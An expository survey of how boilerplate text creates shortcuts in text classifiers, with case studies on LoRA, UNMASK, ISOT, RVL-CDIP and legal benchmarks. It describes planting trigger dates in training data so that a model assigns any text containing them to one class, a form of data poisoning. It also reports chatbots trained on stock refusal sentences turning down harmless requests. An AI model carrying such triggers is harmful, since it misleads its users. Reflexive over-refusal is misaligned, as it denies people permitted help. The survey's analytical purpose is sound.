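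Instead of fine-tuning the whole network, many developers now use low-rank adaptation, or LoRA. They freeze the pretrained weights and train small added matrices, whose size depends on a number called the rank. In *LoRA Users Beware*, Mateos Salles, Goyal and colleagues (2025) put a single date at a random place in every training text of one class and in no text of the other. They then added a date to all 25,000 test texts, and the model assigned 24,686 of them to the class that had contained dates. When they put the dates in the other class's training texts instead, the model assigned 24,488 to that class. A model trained on texts without added dates split the test texts 14,003 to 10,997.

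Because that cue was perfect, the result shows how little text is enough, but not how strongly an ordinary, imperfect link affects a model. In a second experiment, Mateos Salles and colleagues added dates to only half the texts of one class, but used more of them, equal to 10% of each text's length. They measured reliance as the gap in accuracy between test texts with the same pattern and clean ones. For their smallest model, on film reviews, the gap was 20 percentage points at rank 1 and 7 at rank 64. With only one date per text, a higher rank widened the gap instead. So a developer can't choose a safe rank without knowing how much boilerplate the training texts contain.

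The position of the dates made almost no difference. For a somewhat larger model at rank 1, the gap was between 11.5 and 11.7 points whether the dates were at the beginning, at the end or scattered. Country names and web-page markup also produced gaps of 8 and 10 points. Mateos Salles and his co-authors conclude that longer training doesn't make models less sensitive, but in their own results the smallest model's gap at rank 1 fell from 20 points after 500 steps to 5 after 30,000. That fits the theory, in which the model slowly learns to use the content but keeps the shortcut.

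### Refusal sentences in safety training

Companies train chatbots to turn down dangerous requests by showing them examples, and the model answers in these examples often begin with a stock apology. Kim and Kim (2026), in *Refuse without Refusal*, asked whether the apology itself makes models refuse harmless requests that only sound dangerous, such as how to blow up a balloon. They trained several language models on 1,024 ordinary instructions and 256 harmful requests. The requests stayed the same in every version. What varied was the stock sentence and its position, and one version left out the reasons for refusing. These are the results for Llama-3.1-8B, an open model from Meta:

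| Training answers to harmful requests | Complied with harmless requests | Complied with harmful requests |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal sentence, then reasons | 39% | 2% |
| Reasons, then refusal sentence | 60% | 2% |
| Refusal sentence only | 48% | 3% |
| "Thank you for asking!", then reasons | 44% | 2% |
| One of 15 refusal sentences, then reasons | 55% | 2% |
| Reasons only | 71% | 2% |

The harmless requests come from a test called XSTest and the harmful ones from AdvBench. Leaving out the refusal sentence had a drawback, since it raised compliance on a second set of harmful requests from 2% to 6%.

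The boilerplate here is in the text the model learns to write, not the text it reads. If every harmful request leads to the same opening words, the model only has to learn when to produce them, and it can do that from alarming words such as "shoot". If the answer starts with the reasons, its first words depend on what the person asked. The result for "Thank you for asking!" supports this explanation, because that opener has nothing to do with refusing but did nearly as much damage as the apology.

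Kim and Kim also tried to create the link for one word at a time. They added the refusal sentence only to the roughly 51 training answers whose requests contained a chosen word, then tested 50 harmless requests containing that word. Compliance fell from 88% to 72% for "shoot", from 64% to 52% for "steal", and from 82% to 76%, or three requests, for "kill". For "money" it fell from 60% to 36%, but it also fell to 42% in the four models where the sentence was paired with a different word, so most of that drop wasn't specific to "money". Compliance fell for all five words, but with 50 requests each, the sizes of the drops are rough.

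### Testing for association

Outside such experiments, nobody knows in advance which phrase a classifier has learned. The easiest test uses only the data to check whether a phrase and a label occur together more often than chance would explain. The odds ratio measures the strength of this link and doesn't depend on how common the labels are. If the firm added a second copy of every display report, the odds ratio of the closing sentence would still be 16.

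But an odds ratio can be high by luck when a phrase is rare. The z-statistic that Gardner and colleagues propose takes the number of records into account:

z = (p̂ − p₀) / √(p₀(1 − p₀)/n).

Here n is the number of records with the phrase, p̂ is the share of them with the label, and p₀ is the share expected if there were no link. For the closing sentence, n = 600 and p̂ = 0.8. With p₀ = 0.5, the value that Gardner's theory requires for two classes, z is 0.3/0.0204 = 14.7. A firm that only wants to know whether records with the sentence differ from its overall mix of faults should use p₀ = 0.56 instead, which gives z = 11.8, still far beyond chance.

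A developer who tests thousands of phrases will find some high values by chance. The Bonferroni correction accounts for this by dividing the acceptable error rate by the number of tests. Gardner and colleagues tested 28,000 words in SNLI with an error rate of 0.01, so a word's link to a label counted only if the probability of it arising by chance was below 1 in 2.8 million, or a z of about 5. A phrase that appears in 600 records passes if about 60% of them have the same label, so common words can pass easily with only a weak link to a label.

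Rare phrases are less likely to pass the test. "Depot return" appears in 20 reports, all about power supplies. The chance of a fair coin landing heads 20 times in a row is about 1 in a million, and z is 4.5. The phrase would still fail a test corrected for 28,000 phrases, although no phrase in the collection is a better clue. The Benjamini–Hochberg method is a less strict correction that limits the expected share of false alarms among the phrases that pass, instead of trying to prevent every false alarm.

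All these tests assume that the records are independent, but copied records aren't. If every workshop report were in the collection twice, z would rise from 14.7 to 20.8 without any new evidence. Near-duplicates should therefore be removed before counting.

### Testing for reliance

A link between a phrase and a label in the data doesn't prove that the classifier uses the phrase. For logistic regression, a developer can check the weights. A transformer's weights are harder to interpret, so Gardner and colleagues used a cruder test, giving the model a single word as its entire input. For each class, they compared the 50 words with the highest z with the 50 lowest. A model trained on SNLI gave the class a higher probability for the high-z words, by an average of 15 percentage points for entailment, 8 for neutral and 13 for contradiction. For a model trained on a dataset about a hundredth the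 size, the difference was 2 points. They acknowledge that a one-word input is unnatural and that a model may treat the same word differently in a sentence.

Another approach uses real records in which the phrase and the label disagree. The classifier with "fuse" and the closing sentence labels all 120 of workshop A's display reports as power-supply faults, but only 16 of workshop B's 320. This gap suggests that the classifier relies on the closing sentence, but the workshops may also differ in other habits, such as abbreviations, that could explain it.

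Saliency methods score each word by its influence on a model's prediction, but they can disagree badly. In one film review, the word "eastwood" got the highest score from one method and the lowest from another. To find out which methods to trust, Filippova and Ebert (2022), in *Will You Find These Shortcuts?*, planted a known shortcut in BERT's training data. They added two made-up words, "zeroa" and "onea", to some of the reviews and set the label by the order in which the words appeared. Neither word alone indicated the label. BERT then classified every review containing the planted pair correctly, so it must have used both words, and a good saliency method should rank them at the top.

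| Method | How it scores a word | Share of top-ranked words that were planted |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient L2 | Size of the output's response to small changes in the word's vector | 1.00 |
| LIME | Effect of hiding words at random | 0.78 |
| Integrated gradients | Responses added up from a blank input to the real one | 0.71 |
| Gradient × input | Response multiplied by the word's vector | 0.31 |

All the methods easily found single planted words. Filippova and Ebert found that a method that works for one model may fail for another, so the ranking isn't universal. The closing sentence would be harder to find than a pair of words, because it has nine words and any few of them are enough to recognise it. A method that hides one word at a time may therefore rate every word as unimportant.

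The LoRA experiments suggest a rougher warning sign. Where planted dates were present, the model's attention was concentrated on fewer words, and the entropy of that attention was always below 95% of the value for the other class. Mateos Salles and colleagues recommend investigating any dataset that shows this pattern. The pattern is only a reason to look further, because a genuine one-word clue could presumably concentrate attention just as much.

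### UNMASK and the test by editing

The invariance test gives the best evidence of whether a trained classifier depends on a phrase. A developer removes the phrase and checks whether the prediction changes. Deleting the closing sentence from a report that doesn't contain the word "fuse" lowers the predicted probability of a power-supply fault from 0.68 to 0.12, although the fault hasn't changed.

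UNMASK, the system by Ravuru and Srivastava that appeared in August 2026, carries out this test for phrases that nobody has picked beforehand. They tried it first on MNLI, a natural language inference dataset like SNLI but with texts from several genres. It has four stages:

1. **Discovery.** GPT-4o, a language model from OpenAI, reads 5,000 examples without their labels and proposes surface patterns, each with a line of code that checks whether a text has the pattern. It proposed 625. After a second model had checked the code and the program had merged duplicates, 172 remained.
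2. **Association.** The program tests each pattern against each label with the Benjamini–Hochberg correction, requires an odds ratio of at least 1.5, and repeats the test on examples it had set aside. The ten best patterns went on to the next stage.
3. **Verification.** The program first checks for reliance on examples where pattern and label disagree. GPT-4o then rewrites examples to remove the pattern but keep the label. The code confirms that the pattern has gone, and the second model works out the label without being told it. A pattern counts as confirmed if removing it lowers the probability of its label by more than 3 points on average and the drop is statistically significant.
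4. **Repair.** The code sorts the training examples into groups with and without each confirmed pattern, and the developers use these groups to retrain the classifier.

All ten patterns passed the reliance check for both BERT and RoBERTa. The edits then confirmed only nine for BERT and six for RoBERTa, so the reliance check alone would have been wrong, or at least premature, in five cases out of twenty. Half of the patterns are shown here:

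| Pattern | Label | Odds ratio | Average drop after editing | Confirmed for |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The two sentences share more than two words | Entailment | 3.49 | 15.0 points | Both |
| Hypothesis over 1.5 times as long as the premise | Neutral | 3.26 | 11.1 points | Both |
| Negation word in the hypothesis | Contradiction | 2.86 | 7.9 points | Both |
| "And", "but" or "however", then "never" or "always" | Contradiction | 3.35 | 6.7 points | BERT |
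| "Always", "all" or "every", then "never", "none" or "no" | Contradiction | 10.01 | 7.4 points | Neither |

Ravuru and Srivastava introduce 2.86 as the odds ratio of "never", but their detailed results give it for a list of 21 negation words that includes "never". They also use the last pattern to argue that a high odds ratio doesn't guarantee that a model exploits the link. That is true in general, but this pattern is weak evidence for it, because its average drop is nearly as large as that of the negation words. They had 421 edited examples for negation and only 27 for this pattern. With so few, they had about a one in three chance of detecting an effect of the size they saw, so "not confirmed" would be a fairer description than "not exploited".

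On film reviews, UNMASK found patterns with odds ratios averaging about 5, such as lists of words like "superb" and "excellent". The edits confirmed none of the five patterns it could test in one dataset and none of the eight in another, and the average drops were under 1 point. Ravuru and Srivastava had expected this, because such words are part of what makes a review favourable. An edited review still had to be favourable, so it presumably contained other praise that BERT could use.

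The results for toxic comments fit less well with that reasoning. The edits confirmed all ten patterns for both models, including mentions of race and religion, which are plausible shortcuts. But the largest drop, 67 points for BERT, was for insults such as "idiot" and "stupid", and an insult is surely a legitimate reason to call a comment toxic. The edits can show that a classifier uses a phrase, but a person still has to decide whether that use is legitimate.

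The repairs worked, but some gains were larger than others. Ravuru and Srivastava tested the MNLI classifiers on HANS, a set of sentence pairs that share many words, where relying on that overlap often gives the wrong answer. BERT's accuracy rose from 52.4% to 65.0%, and RoBERTa's from 74.5% to 78.6%. Both gains came from training a weak model on the confirmed patterns alone, so that the main model learns less from examples those patterns already explain. For toxic comments, retraining only the last layer on balanced groups worked best. It raised BERT's accuracy on its worst group from 59% to 72%, about as high as an earlier study had reached using hand-labelled groups.

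On MNLI, that second method reduced the average effect of the edits on BERT by 62%, but it also lowered ordinary accuracy by 3.4 points, without a gain on HANS to make up for it. A classifier can therefore depend less on the known shortcuts without getting better at the task. Repairing the film-review classifier for patterns that the edits hadn't confirmed left its accuracy unchanged at about 92%.

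Ravuru and Srivastava also ran the first two stages on RewardBench2, a set of answers for testing reward models, which score a chatbot's answers by how much people would like them. In the safety questions, words such as "sorry" had an odds ratio of 25.5 for the preferred answer. The ratio was 161 for a refusal phrase in reply to a request for personal information, and 22.7 for "let me help you solve this step by step" in maths. They tested no reward model here, so these figures show only associations. An apology may simply be a stock answer where the right response is to refuse. But a reward model that learned to reward the apology itself would encourage the same reflex that Kim and Kim found in their chatbots.

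### Whether the edit changed only the phrase

An edit that removes a phrase can also change a text's length, style or emphasis. In one of UNMASK's examples, the original hypothesis states that neither Hindu nor Buddhist temples may take the pagoda form because no one knows the style. GPT-4o changed it to say that the temples "cannot" take that form because the style is "unknown", and it also removed "all" twice from the premise. These changes removed four of the ten patterns at once. Ravuru and Srivastava acknowledge that an edit can't hold everything else fixed, and that when patterns disappear together, the measured drop is an upper limit on the effect of each. An edit can also change the correct label. A person checked 100 accepted edits and judged that 94 had kept the label. The other six included changes such as "never" to "rarely", which would make a contradiction less certain and could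 rightly lower the probability a classifier gives it.

Fixed boilerplate is easier to edit than negation because a program can delete the exact string without a language model rewriting the text. But deletion also shortens the report and may make it unlike anything in the training data, since workshop A never sent out a report without the sentence. A developer can check whether these side effects changed the prediction by deleting a different sentence of similar length, or by replacing the closing sentence with another harmless one. If the prediction changes only when the closing sentence is removed, length isn't the reason. A developer can also test the dependence by adding the sentence to workshop B's reports, which imitates what happens when workshop B adopts the template.

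Retraining gives stronger evidence about the cause because only the phrase in the training data changes. Kim and Kim could show that the refusal sentence causes unnecessary refusals because they trained otherwise identical models with and without it in the data. But retraining takes the most compute of any of the tests, and it requires a suspect phrase to begin with.

A prediction that stays the same after an edit is weaker evidence than one that changes. Suppose workshop A's reports also have a distinctive heading. If the classifier has learned both the heading and the closing sentence, either may be enough to identify the workshop, so deleting just one may not change the prediction. Only deleting both would show that the classifier is still sorting by workshop.

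## Test scores that come out too high

On a random split of the two workshops' reports, the rule "closing sentence means power supply" is right for 80% of them, compared with 56% for always answering "power supply". Suppose the firm then reallocates its work so that each workshop receives as many displays as power supplies. The rule is now right for 300 of workshop A's 600 reports and 200 of workshop B's 400, or 50% overall. Its accuracy falls because the mix of faults at each workshop has changed, even though workshop A is still the only one that prints the sentence.

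For any mix, the rule's accuracy is

πy_A + (1 − π)(1 − y_B),

where π is again workshop A's share of the reports, and y_A and y_B are the shares of power-supply faults at each workshop. A random split gives the test set the same three values as the training set, so the result is 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.8. That is a sound forecast for next month if nothing changes. It is too high as an estimate of how well the rule recognises faults.

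The inflated score can also lead a developer to the wrong classifier. The word "fuse" again appears in half of the power-supply reports and 5% of the display reports:

| Classifier uses | Random split | Even mix of faults |
|---|---|---|
| Closing sentence | 80.0% | 50.0% |
| Closing sentence and "fuse" | 82.4% | 59.0% |
| "Fuse" | 69.8% | 72.5% |

A developer who relies on the random split will pick the second classifier. It is the best of the three until the work changes, and then it does 13.5 points worse than "fuse" alone.

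In this example, the score is too high because the training and test reports contain the same provenance mark. Near-identical texts in the training and test sets, label leakage, and boilerplate passages that are easy to reject can have a similar effect.

Let d be the share of test records with a near-identical copy in the training set, t the classifier's accuracy on those records, and u its accuracy on the rest. The overall score is dt + (1 − d)u, which is d(t − u) higher than the score on new records. The increase is small when u is already close to 100%. For example, if a fifth of the test records have copies and the classifier gets all of them right, its score rises by 6 percentage points when u is 70% but by only 0.4 points when u is 98%.

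### Headers and signature blocks as easy negatives

Government records provide an early example of boilerplate that is easy to recognize. Under the Freedom of Information Act (FOIA), US agencies may withhold internal advice that preceded a decision. In *Providing More Efficient Access To Government Records*, Baron, Sayed and Oard (2021) trained classifiers to find paragraphs containing such advice in files from the Clinton White House. A lawyer marked every paragraph as exempt from release or not, and put headers and signature blocks in a separate category because a reviewer can clear them at a glance.

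Correctly rejecting a header raises accuracy but doesn't change F1 on the exempt class, because neither precision nor recall includes correct rejections. Headers do lower the F1 baseline, which is the score of a program that calls every paragraph exempt. That program has a recall of 1 and a precision equal to p, the share of paragraphs that are exempt, so its F1 is 2p/(1 + p). In one batch of 447 paragraphs, leaving out the headers and signatures raised p from 51% to 66% and the baseline from 0.67 to 0.79.

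| Training and test paragraphs | Best classifier and baseline, with headers | Best classifier and baseline, without headers |
|---|---|---|
| Same files, split at random | 0.70 and 0.49 | 0.70 and 0.55 |
| Same official, different reviewers | 0.78 and 0.67 | 0.73 and 0.79 |
| Different officials, same reviewer | 0.54 and 0.49 | 0.53 and 0.55 |
| Different officials and reviewers | 0.74 and 0.67 | 0.78 and 0.79 |

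With the headers included, the best classifier beat the baseline in all four settings. Without them, it did so only when paragraphs from the same document could appear in both the training and test sets. The F1 scores are uncertain by 2 to 5 points, so in the other three settings the classifiers may be about as good as the baseline rather than worse. The words "subject" and "eop" (part of the White House email addresses) were among one classifier's strongest evidence against exemption, so it had evidently learned to recognise headers.

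Text that a person can judge easily may still be hard for a classifier. Baron and colleagues also added 286 paragraphs from documents such as newspaper articles, which a reviewer can clear immediately because they aren't internal. With these paragraphs added, the F1 of logistic regression on the random split fell from 0.70 to 0.67. The classifier received each paragraph separately, with nothing to show what kind of document it came from.

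### The ISOT fake-news corpus

ISOT is one of the most widely used collections for training fake-news detectors. It combines 21,417 articles from the news agency Reuters with 23,481 from outlets that fact-checkers had flagged. Classifiers routinely score above 0.98 on it. In *What Does 99% Accuracy Measure?*, Verma (2026) examined what those scores are based on. Every real article comes from Reuters and no fake one does, so anything that identifies Reuters also predicts the label.

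The most obvious clue is the subject field, which is separate from the article text and has two possible values for real articles and six different ones for fake articles. A classifier that used only this field had an F1 of 1.000. In the text, "(Reuters)" appears in 99.2% of real articles and 0.04% of fake ones. On a random split, 1,739 of the 8,978 test articles (19.4%) had an exact copy in the training set.

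Verma left out the subject field, then removed the agency's name and the duplicates, and retrained a logistic regression on TF-IDF features each time:

| Version of the corpus | F1 |
|---|---|
| Titles and articles, otherwise unchanged | 0.9935 |
| Without the agency's name | 0.9886 |
| Without duplicates | 0.9865 |
| Without either | 0.9814 |

Together, the two changes lower the score by only 1.21 points. The formula predicts that duplicates will have a small effect when the score is this high. Some of that effect may come from the change in class mix, because nearly all the duplicates are fake articles, and removing them lowers the fake share from 52% to 46%.

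The remaining clues come from house style. Real articles tend to contain "said" and the names of weekdays, while fake ones contain "video", "featured image" and "getty", from a photo agency's credit line. These clues are so numerous that deleting the 1,000 words with the largest weights still leaves an F1 of 0.926. They are also easy to learn, since 543 training articles are enough for an F1 of 0.933. When Verma shuffled the labels at random to check the method, the ROC-AUC dropped to 0.497, about what guessing would give.

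### Changed proportions or lost discrimination

Verma then made the test harder by changing the topics. Verma trained the classifiers on Reuters's political news and three of the subject groups of fake articles, then tested them on Reuters's world news and the other three groups. A separate test used later articles. Both changes made fake articles much rarer in the test set. This lowers F1 even if the classifier's error rates on real and fake articles stay the same, because false alarms make up a larger share of the articles it flags as fake.

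To separate the two effects, Verma kept all the fake articles in the new test set and drew a random selection of real ones, just large enough to bring the fake share back to 46%. The adjusted F1 is the average over 20 such draws. The table shows the results for the best of four linear classifiers and for DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT:

| Classifier and test | Fake share | F1 | F1 adjusted to 46% fake | ROC-AUC |
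|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, random split | 46% | 0.991 | 0.991 | 0.9995 |
| Linear, new topics | 12% | 0.807 | 0.943 | 0.987 |
| Linear, later articles | 11% | 0.977 | 0.991 | 0.999 |
| DistilBERT, random split | 46% | 0.999 | 0.999 | 1.000 |
| DistilBERT, new topics | 12% | 0.259 | 0.689 | 0.965 |
| DistilBERT, later articles | 11% | 0.992 | 0.999 | 1.000 |

On new topics, the linear classifier's F1 fell by 18 points, but by only 5 after the adjustment. The best possible cut-off would also have raised its F1 on the unadjusted test set, to 0.889. Verma therefore attributes most of the fall to the changed proportions and a badly placed cut-off, and the rest to a real loss of ability to tell the classes apart.

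That division is only approximate, because the effects multiply. The published precision and recall imply that the classifier called 0.6% of real articles fake on the random split and about 5.5% on new topics. If the error rates had stayed the same, the new proportions of real and fake articles would have lowered F1 only to about 0.97. They lowered it much further because the classifier raised nearly ten times as many false alarms per real article.

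ROC-AUC gives the clearest evidence that the classifier was worse at separating real from fake articles on new topics, since it depends on neither their proportions nor the cut-off. The classifier rated a real article as more fake than a fake one in about one comparison in 2,000 on the random split, and in about one in 78 on new topics. Verma relies more on average precision, which fell by 5.2 points. Random guessing has an average precision equal to the share of fakes, so Verma is wrong to call the measure immune to the changed proportions. The mistake probably matters little here, because fakes were just as rare among the later articles and average precision there was still 0.996.

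DistilBERT did better than the linear classifier on the random split but much worse on new topics, where it labelled about 77% of Reuters's genuine world news fake. Its F1 on held-out articles from the training topics was 0.9995, so a developer would have had no warning. A better cut-off would have raised its F1 on new topics from 0.26 to 0.80, but it also ranked articles less accurately than the linear classifier, with lower average precision in all five training runs, each of which used a different random seed. Verma concludes that the larger model exploited the shortcut more efficiently. This result comes from one architecture with standard settings, so it doesn't prove that larger models always do worse.

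The new-topics test also does not isolate the effect of source. All the real articles on both sides of the split came from Reuters, so a classifier that had learned the agency's style should have passed. DistilBERT had evidently learned something narrower, closer to the style of Reuters's political coverage. Verma acknowledges that the subject groups differ in topic, section and time of collection at once. The test on later articles did not change any of these enough to matter, and both classifiers passed it easily.

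Verma tested the classifiers on new sources using LIAR, a set of 1,267 short political statements that the fact-checking site PolitiFact had rated. Logistic regression, the linear classifier and DistilBERT had ROC-AUCs between 0.54 and 0.57, and none was as accurate as always answering "real", which is correct for 56% of the statements. The statements average 18 words, compared with 415 for ISOT articles, so differences in length and format may explain part of the failure, but the results give no evidence that the classifiers had learned anything about whether a text is true.

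### Litigation codes on scanned pages

RVL-CDIP is the standard collection for testing document classifiers. It has 400,000 scanned pages of 16 types, such as letters, memos and invoices, all from lawsuits against American tobacco companies. During the litigation, the parties stamped identification codes on the pages. Larson and Leach (2026), in *Data Quality in RVL-CDIP*, found these codes on 92% of the 11,200 pages they sampled.

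These codes mark where a page came from, and they can also be used to predict its type. Pages with neighbouring numbers tend to be of the same type, perhaps because the companies kept similar documents in the same files. About 99.9% of the codes on handwritten pages begin with a 5. A classifier that used only the codes, including their position, format and number, was right for 69% of the test pages, compared with 6% for guessing.

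Larson and Leach then painted over the codes on the test pages. Donut, a public model that reads the page image, lost by far the most, falling 11 points from 95.2% to 84.2%. The seven image models they trained themselves lost 3.1 to 4.8 points. BERT and RoBERTa, which used text extracted from the scans, lost 1.4 and 1.8 points. A linear classifier on TF-IDF features lost only 0.1 points, presumably because nearly every code on the test pages is a word that did not appear in its training data.

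Models that weren't trained on RVL-CDIP serve as a control. Most became slightly more accurate without the codes, so removing the codes hadn't made the pages harder to classify. The exception was a model that did worse on file folders, where the code is often one of the few marks on the page. When Larson and Leach also removed the codes from the training pages and retrained the models, the retrained models were at most 1.0 point less accurate than the originals.

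The codes helped the image models most on pages with bad labels. A review of the whole collection found errors in about 10.5% of the labels. On the 3,553 test pages that fitted none of the types, fitted several or remained doubtful, removing the codes lowered the image models' scores by 12 to 18 points, compared with 2 to 4 points on the other pages. A model can infer the label of a page that fits none of the types from the page's place in the archive, even though its content doesn't indicate the label.

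At least 35% of the test pages also have a near-duplicate in the training set. Larson and Leach count forms that share a template but have different entries as near-duplicates, since the layout largely determines the document type. The share is 82% for specifications and 4% for handwritten pages. Models trained on the collection were 1.8 to 4.2 points less accurate on the test pages without a near-duplicate than on the full test set. The accuracy of five image models not trained on the collection changed by between −0.1 and +1.4 points, so the remaining pages weren't generally harder.

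The test set has 54 pages that contain only the placeholder "IMAGE NOT AVAILABLE ONLINE", and 43 of them are labeled "advertisement". All 45 classifiers that Larson and Leach had trained on the original labels classified every one of these pages as an advertisement, so each classifier was 80% accurate on pages with no content to classify.

### Texts that contain their own label

The secrecy markings in State Department cables are a more direct problem because they state the label. Zainab and colleagues attribute the drop in accuracy from 99.0% on the raw cables to 86.3% on the cleaned ones mainly to these markings. But some of that 12.7-point drop could come from differences between the two samples. After cleaning, the team drew 16,000 cables at random and adjusted the numbers so that the classes were nearly equal, with 52% sensitive. They didn't report the size or class mix of the raw sample.

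Even 86.3% may be too high, partly because the sensitive cables are much longer than the others, with a median of 276 words against 64. Zainab and colleagues found that a classifier using only length was much less accurate than the rest, but they give no figure, and length could still help in combination with other clues. They also found no leftover markings among the 15 strongest words for each class, but a list that short could easily miss a rare one.

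*Multi-Legal-Bench* (Ovcharov, 2026) made a cleaner comparison by testing language models on the same court decisions with and without the label. The decisions came from France, the Netherlands, Poland, the Czech Republic and Lithuania. The models had to identify, for example, the type of court or the form of the decision, both of which are often stated near the top of the document. The correct answers came from the court registries.

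To see how much this gives away, Ovcharov wrote a simple keyword search that looks for the names of the possible labels in the first 1,500 characters. It picks the longest name it finds, or the most common label if it finds none. Ovcharov then masked the label names and repeated the test with nine language models that had not been trained on the task.

| Task | Most common label | Keyword search | Keyword search after masking | Median change for the nine models |
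|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dutch, form of decision | 50% | 96% | 51% | −15.6 points |
| French, type of court | 33% | 84% | 33% | −1.1 points |
| Polish, form of decision | 33% | 66% | 33% | −8.3 points |
| Lithuanian, type of case | 25% | 49% | 25% | −14.8 points |

Across six such tasks, accuracy fell significantly in 39 of 54 combinations of model and task. The Dutch task had the most extreme results. Before masking, the nine models were within 0.6 points of each other. After masking, Qwen3 32B, an open model from Alibaba, fell from 99.8% to 52.3%, while Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 went from 100% to 99.9%.

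The French results show that a model may not need the label even when it is easy to find. The keyword search scored 84% on the French documents, but most models did almost as well without the names. They may still have used other clues. Half of the Dutch documents, for example, are opinions from the Procurator General's office, whose name the mask didn't cover. The 99.9% is therefore an upper limit on what Claude Sonnet 5 can do without such clues.

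Some of the leakage came from how Ovcharov collected the texts. Every Lithuanian decision had a header from the court portal that gave the type of case. Removing the header lowered the keyword search's score from 75% to 49%, even before any masking. The names in the decisions themselves, unlike the header, will still be there in real use, so a clerk who sorts finished judgments can rely on them. For that job 99.8% isn't inflated, but it is far too high as a measure of how well Qwen3 32B understands Dutch law.

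### Why the losses differ so much

Removing the giveaway text lowered scores by about one point in ISOT and by up to 48 points in the Dutch decisions, but these experiments didn't all measure the same thing.

| Removed text | Classifier | Training after removal | Score before | Score after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agency name and duplicates, ISOT | Logistic regression | Yes | 99.4 (F1) | 98.1 (F1) |
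| Codes, RVL-CDIP | Donut | No | 95.2% | 84.2% |
| Codes, RVL-CDIP | BERT | No | 92.3% | 90.9% |
| Codes, RVL-CDIP | BERT | Yes | 92.3% | 91.4% |
| Secrecy markings, cables | Logistic regression | Yes, on a separate sample | 99.0% | 86.3% |
| Label names, Dutch decisions | Qwen3 32B | No | 99.8% | 52.3% |

Erasing a phrase only from the test records measures how much the existing classifier relies on it, while retraining without the phrase shows whether a classifier can do as well with the rest of the text. ISOT's 1.21-point drop was measured after retraining and Donut's 11-point drop was not, so the two figures aren't comparable. Nobody has retrained Donut without the codes. The retrained RVL-CDIP models, which lost at most 1.0 point, are a better comparison for ISOT.

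A model may replace one shortcut with another, just as a distinctive heading could identify workshop A once its closing sentence was removed. ISOT has hundreds of similar cues, including "said", "video" and the weekdays. On RVL-CDIP, the retrained models could use the content of the page, which does show whether it is an invoice, or the near-duplicates still in the training set.

Secrecy markings are harder to replace because an official classifies a cable partly based on circumstances that the text may not mention. The remaining words therefore predict the label less reliably. In the Dutch decisions, other clues were available, and Claude Sonnet 5 used them but Qwen3 32B didn't.

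A test score can be much too high even if it drops only slightly when boilerplate is removed. Classifiers trained on ISOT lost 1.21 points when the news agency's name and the duplicates were removed, but they scored close to chance on statements from other sources.

### Higher scores after the repairs

Cleaning a collection can also raise the score. Larson and Leach corrected the labels in RVL-CDIP where they could, and dropped the test pages with no single correct label or with a near-duplicate in the training set. They also erased the codes from all the pages. The 13 models that they retrained were then 0.9 to 2.9 points more accurate than before. LayoutLMv3, which uses the text, the layout and the image, was the most accurate of them:

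| Change to RVL-CDIP | Effect on LayoutLMv3 |
|---|---|
| Corrected labels | +2.7 points |
| No codes | −0.3 points |
| No near-duplicates in the test set | −1.8 points |
| All three | +1.7 points, from 94.8% to 96.5% |

The codes and duplicates raised the original score, while the wrong labels lowered it. The separate effects add up to about half a point, compared with 1.7 points for all three together. The difference arises mainly because wrong labels are more common among pages without a near-duplicate, so part of the drop that seemed to come from removing the duplicates was due to those labels.

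Some of the gain comes from an easier test, since it no longer includes pages that people couldn't assign to a single type. Better training labels also helped. After training on the original labels, LayoutLMv3 repeated the original mistake on 76% of the test pages whose labels Larson and Leach had corrected. Its score on the corrected test set rose from 94.6% to 97.5% after retraining.

Training on the corrected labels helped much more on 1,002 documents from other sources, most of them more recent. It raised LayoutLMv3's accuracy from 83.7% to 97.2% and the image models' accuracy by 10 to 16 points. When the codes were also removed from the training pages, accuracy fell by 1.4 to 3.3 points for the image models and by 1.1 points for LayoutLMv3, even though the new documents had no such codes.

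## Missing information, false confidence and misleading comparisons

A repair report that consists of "No fault found. Unit returned to customer." gives a classifier no way to tell which part failed. Suppose 300 of the two workshops' 1,000 reports are like this, apart from workshop A's closing sentence, and have the same mix of workshops and faults as the other 700. A classifier that ignores the closing sentence can do no better on these 300 than to answer "power supply" every time, which is right for 56%. If it is right for 95% of the other reports, its overall accuracy is

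0.7 × 0.95 + 0.3 × 0.56 = 83.3%.

A classifier that uses the closing sentence on the empty reports is right for 80% of them. With the same 95% on the rest, it gets

0.7 × 0.95 + 0.3 × 0.80 = 90.5%.

The two classifiers are equally good at reading descriptions of faults, yet their scores differ by 7.2 points.

| Accuracy on the 700 informative reports | Overall, ignoring the sentence | Overall, using it on the 300 empty reports |
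|---|---|---|
| 90% | 79.8% | 87.0% |
| 95% | 83.3% | 90.5% |
| 100% | 86.8% | 94.0% |

Without the sentence, even a perfect reader scores only 86.8%. A classifier that uses the sentence scores slightly higher, even if it misreads one informative report in ten. Once workshop B prints the sentence too, the scores in the right-hand column drop to those in the middle column.

A classifier gives identical texts the same answer, so its accuracy on empty reports containing only "no fault found" cannot exceed the share with the most common label. If the phrase is more frequent for power supplies, it is a real clue, and this ceiling is higher.

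### Details missing from vulnerability entries

*Predicting Missing Information of Key Aspects in Vulnerability Reports* (Guo, Xing and Li, 2020) examines 120,103 CVE entries from 1999 to 2019 for six details: the product, the type of vulnerability, its root cause, the kind of attacker, the impact and the method of attack. Nearly every entry names the product, but the other details are often missing. About 71% of sampled entries follow one of two sentence templates suggested by the CVE programme. Both templates end with "via" and the method of attack, so a writer who doesn't know the method can still complete the sentence with "unspecified vectors".

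*Domain-constrained Synthesis of Inconsistent Key Aspects in Textual Vulnerability Descriptions* (Han, Pan and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar count for 1999 to 2023 in CVE, IBM's database, a Japanese database and a Chinese one.

| Detail | Missing from CVE (Guo and colleagues) | Missing from the most complete of four databases (Han and colleagues) | Missing after merging all four |
|---|---|---|---|
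| Root cause | 85% | 49% | 23% |
| Type of vulnerability | 56% | 32% | 15% |
| Method of attack | 38% | 20% | 9% |
| Kind of attacker | 28% | 34% | 20% |
| Impact | under 6% | 38% | 17% |

For CVE alone, Han and colleagues found that 59% of entries lacked a root cause, down from 85% in the older count by Guo's team, but the drop doesn't show that the entries improved. Guo's team extracted the details with hand-written rules and Han's used a language model, and their figures for impact are so far apart that they must have counted different things. A missing root cause also isn't always a defect, because the CVE guidelines ask for either a vulnerability type or a root cause. About 42% of the entries in the older count had neither.

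Merging the databases would improve the best possible performance of a classifier that needs the root cause. It would also mix the house styles of four publishers.

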